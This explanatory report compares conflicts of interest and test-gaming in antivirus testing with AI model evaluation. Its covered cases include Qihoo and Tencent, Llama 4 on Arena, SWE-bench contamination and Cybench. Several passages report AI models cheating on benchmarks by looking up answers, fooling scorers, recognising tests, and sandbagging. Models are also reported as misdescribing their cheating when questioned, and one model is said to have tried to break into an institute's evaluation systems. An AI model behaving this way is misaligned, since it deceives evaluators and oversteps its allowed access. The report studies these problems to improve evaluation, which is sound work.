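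SE Labs does not publish comparative tests sponsored by one of the competitors, because readers would wonder whether the tester had favoured the sponsor or repeated the test until the sponsor's product won. Vendors in its group tests must decide before the test starts whether to publish. For a report on a single product, however, the vendor pays and decides after seeing the result. Most of the laboratory's work is private, but SE Labs suggests that readers can make their own comparison from several published single-product reports. That comparison would leave out products whose vendors disliked their results, and readers cannot tell how many there are.

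Some testing labs disclose who paid for a test. AV-TEST's *International Presence and Publications* names the sponsor of each commissioned report, including a comparative test of VPNs (services that encrypt and reroute a user's internet traffic) that Kaspersky commissioned in 2022. AV-Comparatives also publishes commissioned tests and names whoever ordered them. Readers can then see who may have chosen the competitors and the date, but not how many other tests the sponsor paid for and didn't publish.

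### Letting buyers or the public pay

Vesselin Bontchev, a veteran antivirus researcher, thought the people who use test results should pay for them. Harley agreed in principle and said he would find testers' claims of independence easier to accept if the testers relied less on the vendors they test. But he doubted that enough buyers would pay. Some large companies buy reports, while the general public pays mostly through magazines and consumer organisations that commission tests.

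A magazine can influence the outcome of a test even if it has no product in it. It sets the budget, which limits the method, and it decides how to turn the laboratory's data into a ranking. Harley recalled that two magazines in different countries used the same test, but one ranked a product first and the other ranked it last. In *The "caught red-handed" league*, he also warned that advertisers may affect a magazine's verdict.

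Public money avoids most of these problems. AV-Comparatives receives funds from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck, and universities contribute staff time and student projects. These funders can steer research towards subjects that interest them, but they have no antivirus product to promote. AV-Comparatives calls subsidies an important part of its income but does not say how large a part, so it is hard to judge how well it could manage without vendors' money.

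NSS Labs made the best-known attempt to fund testing with money from buyers. It sold research subscriptions to large companies and did not charge vendors to enter its group tests. Subscribers could also use a service that continually ran live attacks against security products and showed which ones got through. Such subscribers influence which products a tester covers, because they want to know about the ones they own or might buy. They gain nothing from a flattering result, but they may want exclusive access to the results they paid for, in which case bad results reach only them and not the public.

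Vendors still paid NSS Labs for private tests and for licences to quote its findings, and the company later fought some of them in court. A private equity firm, Consecutive, bought it in 2019. NSS Labs closed the following year and blamed the pandemic. Private American companies seldom publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was the pandemic, too few subscriptions or the expense of the lawsuits. The closure is therefore weak evidence against buyer-funded testing, though it gives others little encouragement to try it.

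Cylance, a vendor that had quarrelled with several laboratories, proposed that buyers do their own testing. The website TestMyAV offered them instructions and malware. MRG Effitas, a testing company, pointed out that the site's chief executive also ran Cognition, which resold Cylance's product. The site recommended disguising malware with certain packers, tools that compress or scramble a program. According to MRG Effitas, Cylance's product flagged everything two of those packers produced, harmful or not. A buyer who followed the instructions and tried only malicious files would therefore see perfect detection and none of the false alarms. MRG Effitas was defending its own business, but its complaint shows how a vendor's partner can influence a test that the buyer pays for and carries out.

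### The defence that testers sell their reputation

Testers reply that their business depends on a reputation for honesty. Vendors pay for awards because buyers trust them, and if a laboratory sold awards to bad products, vendors would soon stop wanting them. SE Labs says it turns down sponsored comparatives because they always lack credibility when the paying vendor wins. It gives up some income to protect the value of its other reports.

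Harley thinks the constant negotiation between the big certification testers and the vendors who are their customers helps keep both sides honest. This view has some merit. Vendors in a comparative test watch one another closely, and a vendor that loses unfairly has the expertise and the motive to complain.

The argument is weaker when no one has a reason to object. If a laboratory makes its test a little too easy for everybody, each vendor gets a better award and only the buyers lose, most of whom cannot tell. Certifying the laboratory's management does little to prevent this. TÜV Austria, an inspection company, has certified the management system at AV-Comparatives, which shows that the laboratory follows an orderly process, but such a process can still include a pass mark that is too low.

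Reputation has also failed as a safeguard in financial auditing, which depends on it at least as much. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron. It ignored signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees, as Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They add that research has found that such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that suit management. AV-Comparatives and SE Labs also sell consultancy to the companies they test, though the sums are surely much smaller, and a published table of twenty competitors is harder to distort than one company's accounts.

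### An experiment with pollution auditors

No one has randomly assigned antivirus testers to different payers, so the best controlled evidence on whether the payer matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to try a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

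The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward or punish anybody.
- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
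- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old system, and found that many of the audits there were false. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

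Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

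The experiment doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool makes them honest, because no group of factories got that change alone. Auditors may have become more truthful because the factory no longer paid them, because it could no longer choose them, or because someone might repeat their measurements the following week. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as one in which factories still chose and paid their auditors but engineers checked the readings.

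The result also comes from an extreme case. A Gujarati factory wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator and had little reason to care whether anyone else believed it. A security vendor wants an award that customers will believe, and its competitors read the same report, so outright falsification is probably less common in antivirus testing than it was in Gujarat. The Gujarat audits more closely resemble a single-product report or a confidential assessment of an AI model, where the company chooses the tester and no rival sees the evidence.

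### Who pays for AI evaluation

METR relies mainly on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a real subsidy, because running a frontier model through long tasks many times is expensive. A developer that disliked a report could stop providing the tokens.

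Losing free tokens would probably hurt METR less than losing its largest client would hurt a commercial auditor, because no salaries depend on the tokens. Providing tokens also gives a developer no obvious way to change a score. Developers have more influence over which models METR tests, because a donor could pay for METR's tokens but could not supply an unreleased model.

Apollo Research also started with philanthropic money in 2023, including a grant of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. Grants like this give a developer no financial hold over the evaluator, but a fee for a particular evaluation would, especially if the developer might order another for its next model. Someone reading Apollo's result on sandbagging in GPT-5.5 would want to know whether OpenAI paid for the test, who chose the scenarios and whether Apollo could have published a worse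 result. AMTSO's protocol requires antivirus testers to disclose who funded a test, and AI evaluators should be held to at least the same standard.

The dispute over FrontierMath shows what can happen without such disclosure. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced this benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which more than sixty mathematicians had helped write, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after the o3 announcement.

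Some of the mathematicians had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing it until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders had to take the two organisations' word for this. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 so that it could check for cheating.

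OpenAI's payment therefore bought a good deal of influence over what the benchmark contained and when the public learned who had funded it. It did not stop Epoch from testing other companies' models or from publishing a result that was awkward for OpenAI. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, below the score OpenAI had reported in December. The gap does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two sets of problems differed. But a funder that controlled the results would hardly have wanted this one published. The late disclosure still did harm, because readers in December had to judge a startling score without knowing that the company reporting it had seen the answers.

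Arena is much closer to a commercial antivirus laboratory. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns millions of these votes into a public ranking. The project became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors. That September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including developers whose models it ranks. By December its sales were running at about $30 million a year.

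Visitors vote without knowing which model is which, so Arena cannot raise a customer's rank as easily as a Gujarati auditor could write down a lower number. Arena also ranks models from companies that buy nothing. Still, it decides which votes to discard as spam, how to correct for long or prettily formatted answers, and which categories to publish. Each decision helps some models and harms others, and Arena sells to the developers of those models. Customers also buy detailed information on what voters like, much as vendors buy feedback from AV-Comparatives. Developers test unreleased models privately on Arena too, which raises the question of which results they let the public see.

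Arena has a second conflict of interest through one of its investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helped lead the 2025 investment, has also invested in the AI developers Mistral and xAI. There is no evidence that the firm has tried to influence the ranking, and most of its return from Arena depends on people trusting the ranking. The antivirus laboratories make the same argument about their own reputations, and it is weak in both cases because few readers could detect a small bias.

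### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers keep funding assessments but no longer choose the assessor. Leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the organisations that examine their models. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they estimated that the top companies each spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year on this, which would make each contribution roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large listed American companies pay for a financial audit. Charitable donors could also contribute to the fund.

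An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve evaluation methods. Assessors could assess a company only for a set period, so that they did not become dependent on it or too friendly with its staff. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

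This system is the closest of those discussed here to the one in Gujarat. Developers could not hire a lenient assessor or withhold the next contract from a strict one, which should reduce the pressure on assessors to report favourable results. It would do less to limit developers' influence over the content of the tests. Industry would help write the list of approved methods, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, would provide the first money and bring the founders together. Whether the public would see bad results would depend on transparency standards that nobody has written yet.

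The plan also lacks the repeat measurements that may explain much of the improvement in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie want a second person to check important decisions, but that person could approve a report without rerunning any tests. The fund could pay another organisation, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, to rerun a random sample of each assessor's tests on the same version of the model. Each test would need enough repetitions to tell whether differences in the results came from chance or poor testing. This would cost more, but $10 million a year from a single company would pay for many reruns.

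The harder problem is that companies would join voluntarily, so one that disliked its assessments could stop paying, just as vendors stopped entering MITRE's tests, or keep paying but refuse access to its newest model. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer cheaper cover to companies that agree to be assessed, and that liability laws will make that cover worth buying. They acknowledge that insurers will find this difficult, because an AI disaster, unlike a car crash, could affect the whole world at once.

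## Whether developers tune to the test

A developer with no influence over the tester can still engage in test-specific tuning, which means changing the product in ways that raise a test result without an equal gain for users. In the spring of 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin caught two large Chinese vendors doing this within a week of each other. Qihoo 360 submitted a different configuration from the one its customers used. Tencent gave testers and customers the same product, but built it to run faster on the programs AV-TEST used to measure speed. Both cases have close parallels in AI, where a model can also learn to exploit a test even though nobody taught it to.

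### Submitting a different product

Qihoo gave its antivirus software away and had about 509 million monthly users on PCs at the end of 2014. The software contained several detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Qihoo wrote one of them, QVM, and licensed another from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender. Qihoo's test results had been middling until early 2015, when it tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST round, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

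On 20 April 2015, an anonymous article accused Qihoo of cheating in AV-Comparatives' tests. The article appeared on a platform owned by Baidu, a Qihoo rival, and prompted an investigation by three testing laboratories, according to *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He Yini, China Daily, 2015). Ten days later, the laboratories published their findings in *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Every version Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, users in Qihoo's main markets got Bitdefender off and QVM on by default. They could change the settings, but most people never do. The laboratories' data suggested that the users' configuration gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms.

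Qihoo had also made smaller changes to the tested product, pointing its online lookups at servers near the laboratories and switching on detection of pirated software. Some of the altered versions were on what looked like public pages of Qihoo's websites, so a tester who downloaded the product there could still have got one of them.

Qihoo 360 replied that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it left the Bitdefender engine off for the public because most of its users had weak computers, and that it had ignored that limit to suit laboratory conditions. It added that users could switch on any engine they liked.

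The laboratories disputed Qihoo's account of the disclosure, saying the company had confirmed the difference only after several requests for information about its third-party engines. Even if Qihoo was right, telling the laboratories did not help a buyer who saw only the ranking. By Qihoo's own explanation, most users' computers were too weak for the tested configuration, so the score was for a product that most users could not comfortably run.

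Qihoo's better argument was that Western laboratories classed as malware some add-ons that were popular and harmless in China, and that all Chinese vendors therefore modified their products for foreign tests. That might justify changing which files the product flags, but hardly swapping the engine.

The laboratories revoked every certificate and ranking Qihoo had earned that year. Qihoo said it would leave their tests, and an American law firm began investigating on behalf of its investors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. AMTSO's later protocol asks vendors to disclose differences of this kind. A vendor can comply simply by disclosing the difference, so the rule helps buyers only if the tester then rejects the altered product or tells readers about it. The special settings that vendors used in MITRE's 2024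 test raise the same problem.

Meta did something comparable with Llama 4. When it released the models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which placed the model second in the public ranking. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had adjusted for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. About a week later, Arena added the version of Maverick that anyone could download, which was a different model, and it ranked 32nd.

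Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, so Meta, like Qihoo, could say it had declared the difference. Arena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers, and changed its rules. Meta denied having trained on test questions. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

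The experimental Maverick was one of many variants that Meta tested on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, counted 27 that Meta had tested privately before the Llama 4 launch. A developer could test several variants and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and their colleagues came from universities and from Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Arena.

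Choosing the best of many variants raises a score partly because voters really do prefer some variants, and partly through luck. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each private score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck directly by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received scores 17 points apart.

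They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In one experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would raise a model's place in the public ranking.

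Arena replied that every developer was free to submit more models for testing, that it published scores only for models released to the public, and that the paper's simulations wrongly treated all variants as equally good. If Arena scores the released model on fresh votes, the points gained by luck disappear, but a developer that runs 27 trials still learns more about voters' tastes than one that runs two. Arena's statement about released models also fits poorly with the case of Llama 4, since Meta never released the version that came second.

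### Recognising the test

AV-TEST measures performance by timing everyday tasks, such as copying data and running programs, while the security product is active. A product that scans less slows the computer less. At the end of 2014, AV-TEST gave Tencent's PC product 2.5 out of six points for performance. By March 2015, Tencent was among the laboratory's top six vendors overall, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015).

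In *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that the laboratory became suspicious when Tencent's results suddenly improved from one month to the next. His staff found that Tencent's scanner skipped programs by name, and that these were exactly the programs AV-TEST used for its timings. They included well-known ones such as Acrobat Reader and others that few people had. When AV-TEST changed its selection for the next round, the new programs appeared on Tencent's skip list.

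To confirm the explanation, AV-TEST changed only the programs' names and ran the test again. Tencent's product became significantly slower. A scanner that examined the programs' contents would have taken about as long as before, so the slowdown is strong evidence that the product was responding to the names.

Antivirus products send their vendors data about the machines they run on, so Tencent could follow a test that AV-TEST had not announced. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that this data made it very hard to keep anything secret (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*). He also warned that criminals who learned of the list could get malware past the scanner by giving it one of the listed names.

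Tencent protested that it had submitted the same product its users got, and that a large gain in speed was worth a minimal loss of security. It said it would take legal action against AV-TEST, as He Yini (2015) reported in *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims*. Tencent did submit the same product, since the laboratories had found the list in all its recent public versions, so it would not have broken a rule against special copies. But users gained little speed, because most of what they did on their computers involved other programs.

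AV-TEST revoked the awards affected since the start of 2015. Accounts of the other penalties conflict. iTnews reported that Virus Bulletin had withdrawn all of Tencent's certificates for that year, whereas Tencent told China Daily that AV-Comparatives would let it keep its awards because the list had not affected AV-Comparatives' tests. In *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry*, AMTSO's board supported stripping dishonest vendors of awards and naming them in public. AV-TEST nevertheless certified one of Tencent's mobile products in November 2015 and was still doing so in March 2018.

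The test may be partly to blame. One commenter on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier. He pointed out that giving files random names takes a few seconds, and argued that testers should assume vendors are devious, just as vendors assume criminals are.

An AI model can recognise a test without any list of names, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to in Apollo's sandbagging test. Apollo also tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

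These findings show that models recognise tests. To learn whether this changes their behaviour, evaluators need a comparison like AV-TEST's, which is harder to arrange because they do not know all the signs a model relies on. Anthropic attempted one in 2025 by suppressing activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour then increased moderately in some of the tests.

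### Training on the answers

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on text that happens to contain the answers. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark of programming ability, has 500 tasks taken from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests, which are small programs that check the code. The bugs, the original fixes and the projects' release notes are public, and many developers train models on such material.

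OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

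At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many of the hidden tests required one particular solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features it had not requested. By this count, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were extremely difficult or impossible to pass on the information given. A model without inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%.

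GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it, information found in the release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

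OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, taking up to 15 turns to extract any memorized material. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. The training data for all three models clearly included some of the benchmark, though OpenAI did not measure how many points this added to each model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

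OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. But models can exploit a different weakness in that benchmark, the record of changes to the code. The company Datacurve found that Claude Opus models got 18% to 25% of their passes this way, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding the answers during the test

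In November 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, distinguished this behaviour from training on leaked answers. A model can look up a solution during a test even if the benchmark appeared after its training ended. It can also fool the scoring without solving the task. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a specific flaw. Instead it sent an endless stream of random data, and the server stopped responding, so the scoring system recorded a success.

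*Cybench* (2024) is especially vulnerable to models looking up answers online, because its 40 tasks come from four hacking competitions, and human competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. In each task, the solver has to find a secret string called a flag. In its records of earlier tests, CAISI found only four cases in which a model had solved a Cybench task with an online solution, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3.

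Kouremetis and colleagues, whose Dreadnode study CrowdStrike cites, searched more thoroughly and found much more. They gave 22 models from seven developers 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty and a web search tool. An AI judge read every transcript, a program searched for suspicious commands the judge might have missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Every model attempted every task three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with a plain request to solve the task legitimately, and once with a warning that the evaluation was monitored and cheating meant automatic failure. One model's run with the plain request was unusable.

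| Instruction | Passes | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating | Clean passes as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 | 132 | 26.1% |
| Plain request | 204 | 30 | 174 | 36.0% |
| Severe warning | 185 | 11 | 174 | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The paper concludes that cheating made scores up to five times as high. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two without cheating.

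The paper's own data suggest this overstates the inflation. When asked to work legitimately, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. These models had often looked up answers they could have worked out. Across all models, the pass rate was 41.5% without an instruction, and the clean pass rate was 36.0% after the plain request, so cheating may have added about five or six points to the average rather than the 15 points the paper attributes to it. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the paper warns against interpreting a single model's difference of four tasks or fewer.

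"Cheating" is also a harsh word for the condition without an instruction, where the models had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. The UK institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating more narrowly, as taking a shortcut that the rules prohibit or that lies outside the task's scope. The Decoder reported that all five models tested still attempted to cheat, each in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alarm.

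Nobody had told these models to cheat, and their developers had no obvious wish for them to attack a government institute. Training probably contributes to such behaviour, because it rewards whatever the scoring system accepts. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. In July 2026, they reported that later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

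### Matching the response to the cause

A suspiciously high score can therefore have several causes, and a penalty that suits one may be pointless for another.

| Cause | Example | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cheating | Qihoo's engine swap; Tencent's list | Obtain the product as a customer would; disguise the test | Revoke awards, name the developer, inspect later entries more closely |
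| Ordinary optimisation | A vendor fixes the kinds of failure a test exposed | See whether the gain carries over to new samples or tasks | No penalty; change the test regularly |
| Leaked questions | SWE-bench Verified | Ask the model to reproduce answers; compare public and new tasks | Withdraw the score; write private tasks |
| Behaviour nobody intended | Cybench lookups | Read transcripts of the model's actions | Discount the affected passes; close the loophole; ask the developer to change its training |

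Many people want tests because they lead developers to improve their products. If AV-Comparatives tells a vendor which samples its product missed, customers benefit when the vendor improves its detection of that malware family, but gain almost nothing when it only adds those samples to a list, even though its score rises. The vendor may be equally honest in both cases, so the tester should check how the product performs on fresh samples instead of asking about motives.

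Meta's handling of Llama 4 falls between deliberate cheating and ordinary optimisation. Training a model to please people is legitimate, and Meta partly disclosed what it had done. Arena eventually applied the fitting remedy by ranking the publicly available version. It could also publish how many variants each developer has tried, so that readers can allow for developers choosing the one that scores best.

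An evaluator should penalise a developer for leaked questions only if the developer knew about them and concealed it. Otherwise, revoking an award would punish a company for training on public code, which nearly all its competitors also do. Private tasks are a better defence, but they are expensive, and they stay private only if the evaluator can run them without showing them to the developer.

Even when a developer didn't intend its model to cheat, only the developer can train it to stop. Until then, instructions can help. The severe warning cut the share of tasks on which models attempted to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.2% to zero. But the warning also implied that someone was watching, so the result doesn't show how the models would behave without that cue. Even with the warning, eight models passed tasks by cheating, and seven began searching their own test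 environment for the flag, which they had not done before. Cutting off the internet and removing solution files from the environment are more reliable than a warning.

Asking the model whether it cheated is even less reliable. The British institute found that models, when questioned, described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the model did, but few developers appear to do this for hacking tests. Kouremetis and colleagues checked reports from seven developers. Four of the seven evaluate hacking ability, and none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating.

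### A worked comparison

Evaluators can apply AV-TEST's idea to a model by comparing its results on public tasks with its results on new ones. Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 public tasks and 78 of 100 new tasks that experts judge to be equally difficult. The gap is 12 percentage points. Some gap could arise by chance, so the evaluator calculates its standard error:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.051

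or about 5 points. The gap is 2.3 times as large as its standard error. If the model were really equally good at both kinds of task, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur only about one time in fifty. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that there is a difference but knows little about its size.

The calculation does not show the cause. The model may have seen the public tasks in training, or it may have looked up the answers during the test. The developer may have tuned the model heavily on tasks of the same style. The new tasks may also be harder than the experts judged. AV-TEST did not have this last problem, because renaming a program does not change what it does.

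One way to check the difficulty is to give both sets to an older model, whose training ended before the public tasks came out, with no internet access. If it solves 70 public tasks and 69 new ones, the suspicious model's gap is 11 points larger than the older model's. But this comparison contains the chance variation of four results instead of two, so its standard error is about 8 points, which is too large to support an accusation. With 400 tasks in each set and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, and the evidence would be strong.

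The evaluator could instead copy AV-TEST more closely by keeping the 100 public tasks and disguising them with new file and function names and reworded descriptions. Each task then serves as its own control. If the model solves 14 tasks only in their original form and two only in disguise, the gap is again 12 points, but the standard error is under 4 points. However, a model that has memorised a repair could still recognise the bug under another name, so a small gap would not prove that the model had never seen the answers.

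On the original figures, the evaluator should report 78% as the better estimate of how the model will do on unfamiliar tasks, publish the gap, and ask the developer what it trained the model on. A gap alone would not justify the penalties Tencent received. In that case, AV-TEST had also found that the product skipped exactly the programs in its test, and that the skipped programs changed whenever the test did.

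## What results without a score tell buyers and the public

In theory, a test that produces no score gives vendors less to tune their products for. MITRE has never ranked the products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, but vendors have still tuned to the test and calculated their own scores from its results. Some AI evaluators also give no score and instead write an opinion on a developer's risks.

### How ATT&CK Evaluations work

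ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders do inside a network. It groups techniques, such as stealing the passwords saved in a web browser, under 14 broader goals called tactics. For each round of evaluations, MITRE picks one or more real attacker groups, announces their names and invites vendors to enter. In 2025 it chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking people into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

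MITRE's staff prepare the attack in stages, as Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Analysts study the group's past break-ins and divide its methods into steps. A second team writes tools that carry out those steps on an imitation company network. A third team works out what traces the steps leave, so that MITRE knows what a product should have detected.

Each product can then go through two kinds of test. In the detection test, the product isn't allowed to block the attack, so it has a chance to detect every step. In the protection test, it may block the attack, and MITRE records where the attack stopped. The market research company Forrester described the 2024 round in *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Testing took several days per vendor. After the detection rounds, vendors had a day to change their settings or add detection rules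 and try again. The protection test came last.

MITRE classifies each detection by how much it would tell a security analyst. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, list the levels in the 2022 round:

- **None:** the product recorded nothing.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the event but did not call it malicious.
- **General:** it reported malicious behaviour without explaining it.
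- **Tactic:** it also identified the intruder's goal.
- **Technique:** it identified both the goal and the method.

When an intruder steals saved passwords, for example, a product with telemetry-level detection records only that some program opened the password file. A technique-level alert identifies the activity as password theft from the browser. MITRE also notes whether a detection came late or depended on a settings change.

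Anyone can look up these results, step by step, for every product. MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that ran the programme for MITRE, promised "no scores, rankings, or ratings" on its *ATT&CK Evaluations* page because it wanted to show how each vendor approaches detection. MITRE wants buyers to decide which product suits their own networks. MITRE's Charles Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that earlier tests used different scoring methods and gave inconsistent results. He also warned against comparing results from different years, because each round imitates different attackers.

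These are good reasons to publish the details, but MITRE could also publish a judgement. Wen Masters, a MITRE vice president, has compared the evaluations to the safety certificates that builders and manufacturers earn. Unlike those certificates, ATT&CK Evaluations have no pass mark, so taking part doesn't show that a product caught most of the attack.

### Several winners from the same results

SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of the 109 steps in the 2022 round. TechSpective (2022), a technology site, nevertheless credited Cybereason with the best results in the history of the evaluations. TechSpective advised readers to consult MITRE's website instead of vendors' marketing, but also invited them to a Cybereason webinar in the same article.

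In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. According to Techzine, CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted every step their products detected in any way, including those they only logged. Palo Alto Networks used the stricter analytic count, which excludes steps that were only logged. All three claims could therefore be true, but a customer whose staff never search the logs would get little benefit from detections that appear only there.

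The results showed real differences between products. Techzine puts the average detection rate at 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, so the leading vendors had reason to promote their results. TechSpective (2025) mocked how every well-known vendor finds a way to claim victory each year, but added that some vendors do perform better than others.

Three vendors can each claim to be the best on the same test. Suppose the test includes 100 attack steps and some harmless activity.

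| Product | Steps seen | Steps that raised an alert | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 12 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 1 |

The vendor of product A can advertise the best visibility, the vendor of product B the best detection, and the vendor of product C the fewest false alarms. Product A might suit a bank whose analysts search the logs for intruders, while product C might suit a small firm where one technician has to answer every alert.

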